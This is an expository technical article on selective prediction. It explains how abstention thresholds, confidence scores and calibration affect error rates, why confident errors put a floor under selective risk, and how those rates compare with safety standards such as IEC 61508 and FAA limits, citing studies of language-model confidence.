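# Confident errors and the lowest error rate that abstention can reach in high-stakes automation

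## Abstention, coverage and the error rates that high-stakes work demands

Selective prediction is the study of machine learning systems that may decline a case. Models that sort medical scans, read cheques or answer legal questions get some cases wrong, and for many uses their error rate is too high. If a model can return "don't know" on the cases it is most likely to get wrong, and a person or another system handles those cases, the error rate on the rest falls, even though the model is no better. Declining a case is usually called abstention, though older papers call it rejection or the reject option.

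For abstention to make a system suitable for work in which an error can kill or ruin someone, the remaining answers must rarely be wrong and enough cases must still get an answer. These requirements can conflict, since a system that declines every case makes no errors but is useless.

### The selective predictor

The standard definitions appear in Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*; Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, still works with the same ones. A selective predictor consists of a model f, a confidence score κ and a threshold θ. The model gives an answer f(x) to a case x. The score κ(x) is a number meant to be higher when that answer is more likely to be right. If κ(x) is at least θ, the system answers, and otherwise it abstains. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate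 among those answered cases alone:

coverage = P(answered)

selective risk = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered)

In standard notation, g(x) is 1 if a case is answered and 0 if it is declined, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is then φ = E[g(x)], and selective risk is R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ, where f(x) is the system's answer, y is the true answer and E is the average over all cases. Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve.

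Ten invented cases are enough to draw a risk-coverage curve. Suppose their confidence scores, from highest to lowest, are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.75, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.41, and the answers scored 0.96, 0.62 and 0.41 are wrong.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
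| 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.97 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

Abstention halves the error rate as coverage falls to 70%. Below that, the error rate rises because the threshold removes correct answers while the wrong answer at 0.96 remains. That answer is removed only at 20% coverage, when just two correct answers are left, and they are almost no evidence that the next one will be correct. Confident errors like this limit how low any threshold can bring the selective risk at useful coverage. If the confidence score ranked answers perfectly, all three wrong answers would be at the bottom of the list, and the system could answer seven cases without an error.

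### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier scores every class on a fixed list, and the highest score can serve as the confidence score. A language model writes free text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, without a list of possible answers to compare. Researchers have therefore tried several other ways to measure confidence, four of which are common.

The confidence measure that takes the least compute is the answer's own probability. The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. Long answers get low products just because they are long, so people often use the average or the lowest token probability instead. The probability of a claim is also split among its possible wordings, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

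Another way is to ask the model to state a percentage, or to reread its own answer and judge whether it is true. Without training, models can do this poorly. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They scored these decisions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to the solvable and the unsolvable problems and reaches 1 when every decision is right. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 0.51, little better than a coin toss. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, it scored 0.80.

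Measuring agreement among samples requires no training and no access to the inside of the model. One asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer appears. Semantic entropy refines this count by first grouping the answers by meaning. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group and the sum is over the groups. If four of five samples give a dose of 5 mg, however they word it, and one gives 50 mg, the entropy is about 0.50 (with natural logarithms). If all five agree, the entropy is zero, even if the dose is wrong. Since high entropy means low confidence, one reverses its sign to get a confidence score.

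A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. Engineers train it on questions for which they already know whether the model was right. It is fast to run, but it needs those labelled questions and access to the activations, which is unavailable for most commercial models.

None of these methods is clearly the best. In the same experiments with Qwen3-4B, the lowest token probability in a single answer reached a macro F1 of 0.76, agreement among five answers reached 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers reached 0.75. A probe that used only the question reached 0.71 in a separate set of runs. The three methods that use answers have similar scores, but agreement and semantic entropy require generating five times as much text. The order is tentative because it comes from one small model on one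 kind of problem.

### Calibration and ranking

People want two different things from a confidence score and often call them by the same name. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. A score ranks well if right answers get higher values than wrong ones.

How well a threshold works depends on how the confidence scores rank the cases. Halving every score in the ten-case example would ruin the calibration, since answers that are nearly always right would carry a confidence below 50%. But if the thresholds were halved too, every row of the table would come out the same. Any change that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. If all ten cases instead had a confidence of 70%, the calibration would be perfect, since seven of the ten answers are right. But the score would be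 useless for abstention, because a threshold could only accept all ten or decline all ten.

Yang and colleagues found a real case that is nearly as stark. One of their trained versions of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could in fact solve. But it misjudged which ones it could solve often enough that only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had chosen "solve" every time.

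The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. In experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv kept the classifier fixed and changed only the score. With the highest class probability as the score, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10%. With a score based on how much the output varied when they switched off random parts of the network, it was more than 20%.

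Calibrated probabilities are still needed to read the error rate directly from the score, or to weigh the consequences of an error against those of declining. Setting the threshold doesn't require them if labelled cases are available.

### Chow's rule and the cheque reader

Rejection began with machines for reading print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading damaged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. The resulting rule, as Dalitz describes it in a review of confidence measures for character recognition, rejects a pattern x when the probability of its most likely class is below a chosen threshold t.

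Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of d. If P is the probability of the most likely class, answering has an average loss of 1 − P, so rejecting is better whenever 1 − P is greater than d. The threshold t should therefore be 1 − d. If passing a character to a clerk carries a hundredth of the loss of misreading it, the machine should reject every character for which P is below 99%.

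Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added that one can compute the error rate of such a system from its rejections alone. When the threshold t rises slightly, the newly rejected characters all have the same chance of being wrong, 1 − t, so their number also gives the number of errors removed. This assumes that the system has the true probabilities. Neural networks do not provide them, and the costs are often just as hard to determine, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that disengages. In their method, the user therefore sets the highest selective risk that the application allows, and the threshold is found from labelled cases.

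By the 1990s, researchers commonly compared character readers by the trade-off between error and rejection. NIST, the American standards institute, plotted error rate against rejection rate for the systems entered at one of its conferences. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues reported what fraction of handwritten digits each method had to reject to bring the error rate on the rest below a set level.

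A bank began using one such reader in June 1996. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio) describes the system, a neural network that finds the amount on a cheque, cuts it into characters and looks for the most plausible reading that forms a valid amount. The system can calculate a probability for that reading by comparing the reading's weight with the combined weight of all valid readings. On a natural mixture of business and personal cheques, it read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%. That was good enough to be economically viable, and the system went on to read millions of cheques a month.

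The 1% is a share of all cheques, including those the system declined to answer. The system answered 51 in every 100 and got one of those 51 wrong, so its selective risk was about 2%. Older figures for rejection and newer figures for selective risk can therefore differ by a factor of two, or more at lower coverage, even when the systems perform identically.

### How low is low enough

A misread cheque costs money, and the bank can correct the mistake. Where errors injure people, engineers have long had numerical limits. The most general are the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off, the limit is on the probability that it fails when it has to act, called the probability of failure per demand. The per-demand figures below come from The 61508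 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and the per-hour figures, for systems in frequent or continuous use, come from Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*.

| Level | Failures per demand | Highest failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
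| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ |

The error rates that high-stakes work demands are hard to meet even with simple hardware. The 61508 Association analyses a shut-off system with three pressure sensors, two of which must agree, and two valves, only one of which must work. A basic calculation gives one failure in 777 demands. Allowing for imperfect tests and for faults that affect several parts at once raises this to one in 295, which is SIL 2.

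Aviation is stricter. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American regulator, the FAA, any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems once caused about four accidents in ten million hours, and the authorities aimed for fewer than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They divided that rate among an assumed hundred failure conditions that could each bring an aircraft down, so the limit for each is a share of the limit for the whole aircraft. The FAA treats meeting the numerical limit as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough, and separately forbids any design in which a single failure is catastrophic.

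The medical figure in Goldman and Tsotsos's survey of such limits is harder to apply here because it comes from research. Many drug studies accept a result only if the probability of a false positive is below 0.001. That threshold limits how often chance is mistaken for an effect in a trial, not how many patients a diagnostic system may get wrong.

Error targets in papers on selective prediction are much less strict. Geifman and El-Yaniv set targets from 1% to 6% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and with the 1% target their system still answered 78% of cases. Targets for language models usually range from 1% to 15%. If these rates are treated as failures per demand, 1% is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and 15% is too high even for SIL 1.

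The comparison is rough, and it is unfair in both directions. Selective risk counts every wrong answer, while the standards count only dangerous failures. If one error in a hundred is dangerous, a selective risk of 1% means one dangerous answer in 10,000. On the other hand, a safety system that declines to act when called on has failed, so abstention helps only if a good enough fallback can take over in time. The fallback is often a person, and the British safety regulator HSE assumes in *Control systems* that an operator typically fails on one demand in ten.

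The units also matter. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that the standard's limits per demand apply to systems that have to act no more than once a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a device that faces one demand a year and fails on one in 10,000 has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, exactly the SIL 4 limit for continuous use. The two columns of the table agree only at this rate of one demand a year. A language model that answers 1,000 cases an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes an error every ten hours. If all its errors were dangerous, its hourly failure rate would be ten million times the SIL 4 limit, even though its error rate per case sounds excellent.

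The error rate per patient differs from the rate per answer. Suppose a hospital's model answers twenty questions during each patient's treatment, each with a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, 18% of patients get at least one wrong answer. If the errors cluster on difficult patients, fewer patients get a wrong answer, but some of them get several.

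## Why confident errors put a floor under selective risk

In the ten invented cases above, a wrong answer with a score of 0.96 kept the selective risk above zero until the threshold left only two cases. Confident errors have the same effect in large samples, and a short derivation gives the lowest error rate that a threshold can reach.

Let e(s) be the share of wrong answers among the cases with score s. The selective risk at a threshold θ is the average of e(s) over all cases that score at least θ:

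selective risk at θ = E[e(s) | s ≥ θ]

Raising θ drops the lowest-scoring cases from this average. Eventually only the cases with the top score remain, and the selective risk equals the share of errors in that group. No threshold can reduce it further, because the system must answer or decline all cases with the same score together.

Randomly declining some of the cases tied at the top score would only reduce coverage, since right and wrong answers would drop out in the same proportion. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a comparison of confidence scores for image classifiers, uses the risk expected if tied cases came in random order. The risk-coverage curve is therefore flat across the top group. The same holds without exact ties if the confident errors are spread evenly among the top-scoring right answers, because each rise in the threshold still removes both in the same proportion.

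### A floor in 10,000 cases

Suppose a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 cases right, and its confidence score has only three values.

| Score | Right | Wrong | Coverage with this score as threshold | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 30 | 60.3% | 0.50% |
| Middle | 2,900 | 100 | 90.3% | 1.44% |
| Low | 100 | 870 | 100% | 10% |

Declining 40% of the cases lowers the system's error rate from 10% to 0.5% (30 errors in 6,030 answers). Because 0.5% is the risk floor, the system can meet a target of at most one error in a thousand only by declining every case.

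To reach an error rate of 0.1% while keeping all 6,000 right answers, the top group can contain at most six wrong ones, since 6/6,006 is just under 0.1%. A better score would therefore have to give at least 24 of the 30 confident errors values low enough to remove them from the group. It would probably remove some right answers too. If it removed half of the right answers, only three wrong ones could stay, so it would have to remove 27.

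### AUROC, calibration and the top of the ranking

Researchers often summarise a confidence score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The three-value score has an AUROC of 0.958, higher than any in the language-model experiments described below.

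AUROC gives every pair of a right and a wrong answer the same weight. The 30 confident errors are only 3% of the wrong answers, so they can lower AUROC by at most 0.03. Moving 24 of them to the low group would cut the floor to a fifth of its current value but raise AUROC only to 0.974. Moving the 100 wrong answers in the middle group to the low group would raise AUROC slightly more, to 0.975, but the 30 confident errors would remain and the 0.1% target still could not be met.

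*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on selective prediction for rare diseases, shows that one version of the area under the risk-coverage curve adds nothing to AUROC when the model stays the same. This version averages, over all thresholds, the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong. For a model with accuracy p, it equals p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − p)². In one test, one score did better on this area while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a fixed operating point, although neither difference was statistically clear.

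Good calibration doesn't remove the floor either. Scores of 0.995, 0.967 and 0.103 would be perfectly calibrated here, yet the 30 errors would stay in the top group. Even if the model gave every case in the top group a confidence of 100%, the usual measure, expected calibration error, would be only 0.3 percentage points. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all cases, and that gap is half a percentage point on 60% of them.

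### Curves that turn upward

Raising the threshold lowers the selective risk only if the newly declined cases have a higher error rate than the previously answered cases as a whole. If their error rate is lower, the risk rises. This happens in the 10,000-case example once the 100 wrong answers have moved from the middle group to the low one. Answering the top two groups then gives 30 errors in 8,930 answers, or 0.34%. A stricter threshold removes 2,900 right answers and no wrong ones, which raises the risk to 0.50%. The floor is now 0.34%, at 89% coverage.

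*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports an extreme case. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, answered 85.3% of all questions correctly, but only 55.1% of the 30% where it was most confident and 11.3% of the top 10%. That top 10% contained about 60% of the model's errors. If the model had declined those questions and answered the rest, its error rate on the questions it answered would have been about 6.5%, down from 14.7%.

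Other models in the same test, all since replaced by newer versions, had different curves. Gemini 3.1 Pro had such high confidence in nearly every answer that its curve was flat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same error rate at full coverage, 7.3% and 7.6%. At 30% coverage, Sonnet's was 1.3% and GPT-5.4's was 3.2%, so accuracy alone would not have shown that Sonnet gained more from abstention.

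### Right and wrong answers with zero entropy

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured the floor in four small open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3 and Gemma 3 (4 billion each), and Ministral (8 billion). They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, BioASQ has biomedical questions based on research abstracts, and MedicalQA turns multiple-choice medical questions into open ones. Each model answered each question once with very little randomness, and a language model marked that answer right or wrong. Each model then generated ten more answers with greater randomness, and the researchers calculated semantic entropy from those ten.

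Ties are unavoidable with this score. Ten answers can fall into groups with only 42 different combinations of sizes, so the entropy can take at most 42 values. Every question on which all ten answers agree gets the best value, zero. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it about 60% of the time. Qwen had zero entropy on many TriviaQA questions, some of which it answered correctly and some incorrectly.

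For example, Ministral got about half of the BioASQ questions wrong. Phillips and colleagues marked error rates of 15% or less as a "high-trust" region and tried three scores based on entropy or token probabilities: semantic entropy, the average token probability of the answer, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. None of the three brought the risk-coverage curve into that region at more than trivial coverage. When the researchers used calibration questions to set a threshold for a strict target error rate, the error rate on the test questions was well above the target.

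They then trained a correctness probe, which estimates the probability that an answer will be right from the model's activations just before it starts to answer. The probe gave different values to questions that all had zero entropy, and wrong answers often got lower probabilities. They used a simple regression to combine the probe with each of the other scores. For Ministral on BioASQ, this lowered the floor and brought the error rates closer to the targets.

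The table below compares semantic entropy alone with the combined score. E-AURC is the area between the actual risk-coverage curve and the curve for a perfect ranking. The target miss is the average absolute difference between the target error rate and the error rate on test questions, for targets from 5% to 30%. Lower is better for both.

| Model and questions | AUROC | E-AURC | Target miss (percentage points) |
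|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, BioASQ | 0.811 → 0.791 | 0.132 → 0.114 | 7.1 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 0.844 → 0.910 | 0.094 → 0.046 | 4.5 → 7.7 |
| Llama 3.2, TriviaQA | 0.884 → 0.863 | 0.045 → 0.055 | 4.1 → 4.9 |
| Ministral, MedicalQA | 0.772 → 0.628 | 0.161 → 0.271 | 19.6 → 53.2 |

For Ministral on BioASQ, the probe slightly lowered AUROC but improved both measures of selective prediction. Someone choosing a score by AUROC would therefore have picked the one with the higher floor on selective risk.

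The probe did not always help. Llama on TriviaQA entered the high-trust region with semantic entropy alone, and the combined score was a little worse. On MedicalQA the four models got only 17% to 23% of the questions right, and the probe was hard to calibrate. Across all twelve pairs of model and question set, adding the probe to semantic entropy improved E-AURC in seven and the target miss in five. Phillips and colleagues report more consistent gains over the two weaker scores, where E-AURC improved in nine and eleven of the twelve pairs. Each test set had only about 150 questions. At 20% coverage that leaves 30 answers, where four wrong answers meet a 15% limit and five exceed it, so the exact height of any floor is uncertain.

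Still, Ministral's floor on BioASQ fell when only the score changed and its answers stayed the same. A floor therefore depends on both the model and the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found a much larger effect with Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At a 10% error rate, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions when the score was the answer's average log-probability, but 46.3% when the score was the model's check of its own answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, that check was worse than the sum of the log-probabilities. A claim that a model can reach some error rate by abstaining is thus incomplete without the score and the kind of question.

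### Five reasons for falling short of a perfect score

With a perfect confidence score, a model that is right on 90% of cases could answer exactly those cases and make no errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures classifiers against this ideal. For a model with accuracy a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 if c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. The paper defines the selective-classification gap Δ(c) as this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at coverage c. In the 10,000-case example, the gap is 0.5 percentage points at 60% coverage and 1.1 points at 90%. Adding up the gap over all levels of coverage gives the E-AURC.

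Rabanser and Papernot bound the measured gap by five terms:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

Bayes noise, ε_Bayes, is the ambiguity of the answered cases. If doctors split 70 to 30 over a scan, even the best possible answer has a 30% chance of differing from the recorded label. Rabanser and Papernot tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Its E-AURC was 0.107 on the whole set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. But they sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that are clear but hard for a model.

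The approximation term, ε_approx, measures how far the model falls short of the best possible rule on the cases it answers. Larger models reduce it. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 74.5% of MMLU questions correctly, against 59.6% for the smaller version. It made 37% fewer errors, but its E-AURC, at 0.082, was only 23% lower.

Ranking error, ε_rank, is the accuracy lost because the score selects the wrong cases to answer. It is the average chance of being right among the best possible selection, minus that average among the cases the score selects. Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a classifier, barely affects ranking error. It divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can reorder a few finely balanced cases when there are three or more classes. In the experiments, it improved calibration but left the gap largely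 unchanged. Histogram binning, which replaces all scores within a range with one value, can make the ranking worse because it creates ties. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

Another way to test how much ranking error remains is to train a second model to predict which answers are wrong. If it predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, a better ranking is possible. On CIFAR-10, such a predictor improved the ranking by almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, it improved much more on ordinary classifiers but little on the averaged networks. The correctness probe of Phillips and colleagues is also such a predictor.

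Sampling noise, ε_stat, is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of test cases halves this noise, which makes the estimate of the floor more precise but doesn't lower the floor itself.

The last term, ε_misc, covers incomplete training and distribution shift. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted images, or on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, accuracy fell further below the ideal.

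| Source of the gap | Can more data remove it? | Can a better score remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cases | No | Only by declining them |
| Limits of the model | Partly, as training data | Only by declining the cases it gets wrong |
| Ranking error | Yes, if it trains a better score | Yes |
| Sampling noise | Yes, as test cases | No |
| Distribution shift | Yes, if it comes from the new conditions | Not reliably |

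The five terms give an upper limit on the gap, and they overlap. If none of the 10,000 cases is ambiguous, the 30 confident errors count both as limits of the model and as ranking errors. At 60% coverage, these two terms then add up to 1%, twice the true gap.

Rabanser and Papernot treat ties as a minor part of ε_misc, no larger than the share of cases in the largest tied group. That is reasonable for image classifiers, whose scores have many decimal places. In the 10,000-case example, however, the largest tied group holds 60% of the cases, so the limit on the effect of ties is too loose to be useful. Scores based on a handful of samples produce such large groups.

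### Learners that never make an error

An older theory seems to contradict the floor, because its learners reach an error rate of exactly zero by abstaining. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied programs that answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" and never give a wrong yes or no. A program that always answers "I don't know" would meet this condition, so they also required that a program very probably give that answer on only a small share of cases.

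Their learner keeps a list, called the version space, of all the rules that fit every example so far. It answers a new case only if all the rules on the list give the same answer. The true rule fits every example, so it never leaves the list, and any shared answer must be the true rule's answer.

Suppose a drug is safe below some unknown dose, and the examples show that 40 mg was safe and 60 mg was not. Any cut-off between 40 and 60 mg fits. All of these cut-offs classify 30 mg as safe and 70 mg as unsafe, so the learner answers both cases. Some classify 50 mg as safe and others as unsafe, so the learner abstains. Each new example in this uncertain range narrows it. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites a result that a learner of cut-offs abstains at most about 2 log T times in T cases, which is fewer than 20 times in 10,000.

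Rivest and Sloan extended the method to rules as complicated as the American tax definition of a dependent. A teacher breaks the definition into simple steps, such as deciding whether someone is the taxpayer's child or parent, and the learner keeps a list of candidate rules for each step. The learner can then answer "I don't know" for a very unusual relative, such as a young great-great-great-granddaughter when all the generations between her and the taxpayer have died.

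El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how many cases such a learner can answer. With N possible rules and m random examples, its coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If the number of possible inputs is smaller than N, it replaces N. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, coverage is at least 93%. An ordinary learner that picks any rule consistent with the same examples and answers every case has an error rate of at most 0.1%, with the same probability. Going from 0.1% to zero therefore means abstaining on up to 7% of cases. That share rises quickly with the number of rules, and with a million rules, 10,000 examples are too few to guarantee any coverage.

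El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other learner can answer more cases while guaranteeing zero errors. A learner that answered a case on which two surviving rules disagree would contradict one of them, and that rule might be the true one. The derivation of the floor doesn't apply to this method because the method doesn't threshold a confidence score. Distribution shift in the inputs can reduce its coverage but cannot make a unanimous answer wrong.

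With infinitely many possible rules, coverage can be zero however many examples there are. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. On each side, the region where all the lines that fit the examples agree is a polygon with its corners on the arc, and practically every new case on the arc falls outside it. This arrangement is artificial, and if the cases instead come from a few bell-shaped clusters, the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

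These guarantees assume error-free labels, but language models learn from text full of mistakes and contradictions. A single bad label can cause a confident error. Suppose the true cut-off for the drug is 55 mg, but someone records 50 mg as unsafe. The learner then rules out the true cut-off. The remaining candidates all lie between 40 and 50 mg, and all of them classify 52 mg as unsafe, so the learner confidently labels that dose unsafe although it is safe. Rivest and Sloan's method can tolerate a little noise, but with a weaker guarantee.

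The true rule must also be among those the learner considers. Nobody can show that some setting of a network's weights would answer every question correctly, and a question that leaves out necessary context may have no single right answer.

Even if both assumptions held, a language model that followed this method would answer almost nothing. Many different settings of a network with billions of weights could fit the same training text and still disagree about a new question. The formula for a finite number of rules doesn't help either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token questions, and the guarantee would need more than about two thirds that many examples. Averaging five networks, as Rabanser and Papernot did, checks at most five of the surviving rules, so their agreement doesn't prove that the others agree.

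A year later, El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* dropped the assumptions that the labels are clean and that the true rule is on the list. Under a technical condition, a learner that may abstain can still match the best available rule on the cases it answers, and it declines a smaller share of cases as examples accumulate. Finding that rule in noisy data is computationally hard, however, and the rule itself can make errors. If it is wrong on 1% of the answered cases, the learner is also wrong on 1% of them.

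## How often language models are wrong with high confidence

In the invented example above, thirty confident errors in 10,000 cases put a 0.1% target out of reach. Since 2025, several researchers have counted confident errors in real language models. Their headline figures range from 9% to 72%, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some are the percentage of a model's errors that it made with high confidence. Others are the percentage of its confident answers that were wrong, and only these are selective risks.

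### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can be confidently wrong because it never learned the right answer. To exclude such cases, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the same model could answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work eight months later with more kinds of prompt. Both studies used small open models (Mistral with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion) and short factual questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets.

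Each model answered every question six times, once with the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. A model counted as knowing the answer if all six attempts matched the reference answer exactly. The three smaller models knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and one third of the Natural Questions answers. Most of the other questions got no right answers, and only 3% to 5% got between one and five.

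The researchers then put different introductions before the known questions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate typing errors, describes two students preparing for a test. The later study added ordinary instructions, such as a request for accurate answers. When told to be truthful and accurate, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Depending on the model and the introduction, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions.

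Six right answers might not show that a model knows something, so Simhi and colleagues tested this by changing the models' activations. They calculated the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers, and added it while the model was answering. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never got right. The two groups therefore differ, although most errors in both remained.

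What counts as high certainty depends on a cut-off. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the cut-off t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

The cut-off for certainty was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the natural mix, wrong answers are rare and would hardly affect the sum that determines the cut-off, so the cut-off would be lower and more errors would count as certain.

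In the later study, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were made with confidence above even the stricter cut-off, compared with 10% to 40% in the earlier study. When confidence was measured by token probability, Mistral's share was 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions. Multiplying these shares by Mistral's error rates with ordinary prompts gives confident errors on roughly 0.9% and 3.6% of the questions it knew. These figures exclude confident errors on questions it did not know.

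The label "high certainty" is too strong for some of these errors, because one test with Mistral used a token probability of only 0.5 as the cut-off. A high-stakes system would set a much higher threshold, but some errors would still pass it. In Mistral's instruction-tuned version, which its developers trained further to follow requests, about 20% of the errors on known questions had a probability of at least 0.9.

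The confident errors also recurred more often than chance would predict. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The overlap between different models' errors on known questions, however, was only 9% to 16%.

In tests, error-detection methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Probes on the model's activations did best, and training a probe on a larger share of confident errors improved results slightly further.

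### The same wrong answer fifteen times

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined confident errors as wrong answers that a model repeats. They took a model's most probable answer and 15 random samples, and called the answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning. A separate language model judged whether two answers meant the same by checking whether each implied the other.

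One study counted self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models were tested on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. So as models grow and their overall error rate falls, checking whether samples agree can catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

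To see which scores could detect self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues built pairs of test sets. In each pair, the errors in one set were all self-consistent and those in the other all varied. Both sets had the same number of errors, and each had as many right answers as errors. The table shows the AUROC of each score for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on SciQ. The probe in the last two rows was also trained on SciQ.

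| Score | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's check of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC drops the most on self-consistent errors, mostly because of how these errors are defined. Their entropy is about zero, so right answers can at best tie with them, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Every right answer on which the samples disagree ranks as less reliable than these errors, which lowers the AUROC further. Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

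The falls in the other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't require them. A probe could still separate some of these errors from right answers, as in the experiments of Phillips and colleagues. But its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to 0.73 when the researchers trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ.

Tan and colleagues then looked for help from a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to make the same error consistently. They therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and trained another probe on the second model's activations. The final error score is a weighted average:

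score = (1 − λ) · (probe on the first model) + λ · (probe on the second model)

The value of λ was chosen on separate validation questions. The second model reads the answer only once, which takes much less compute than generating ten or more samples.

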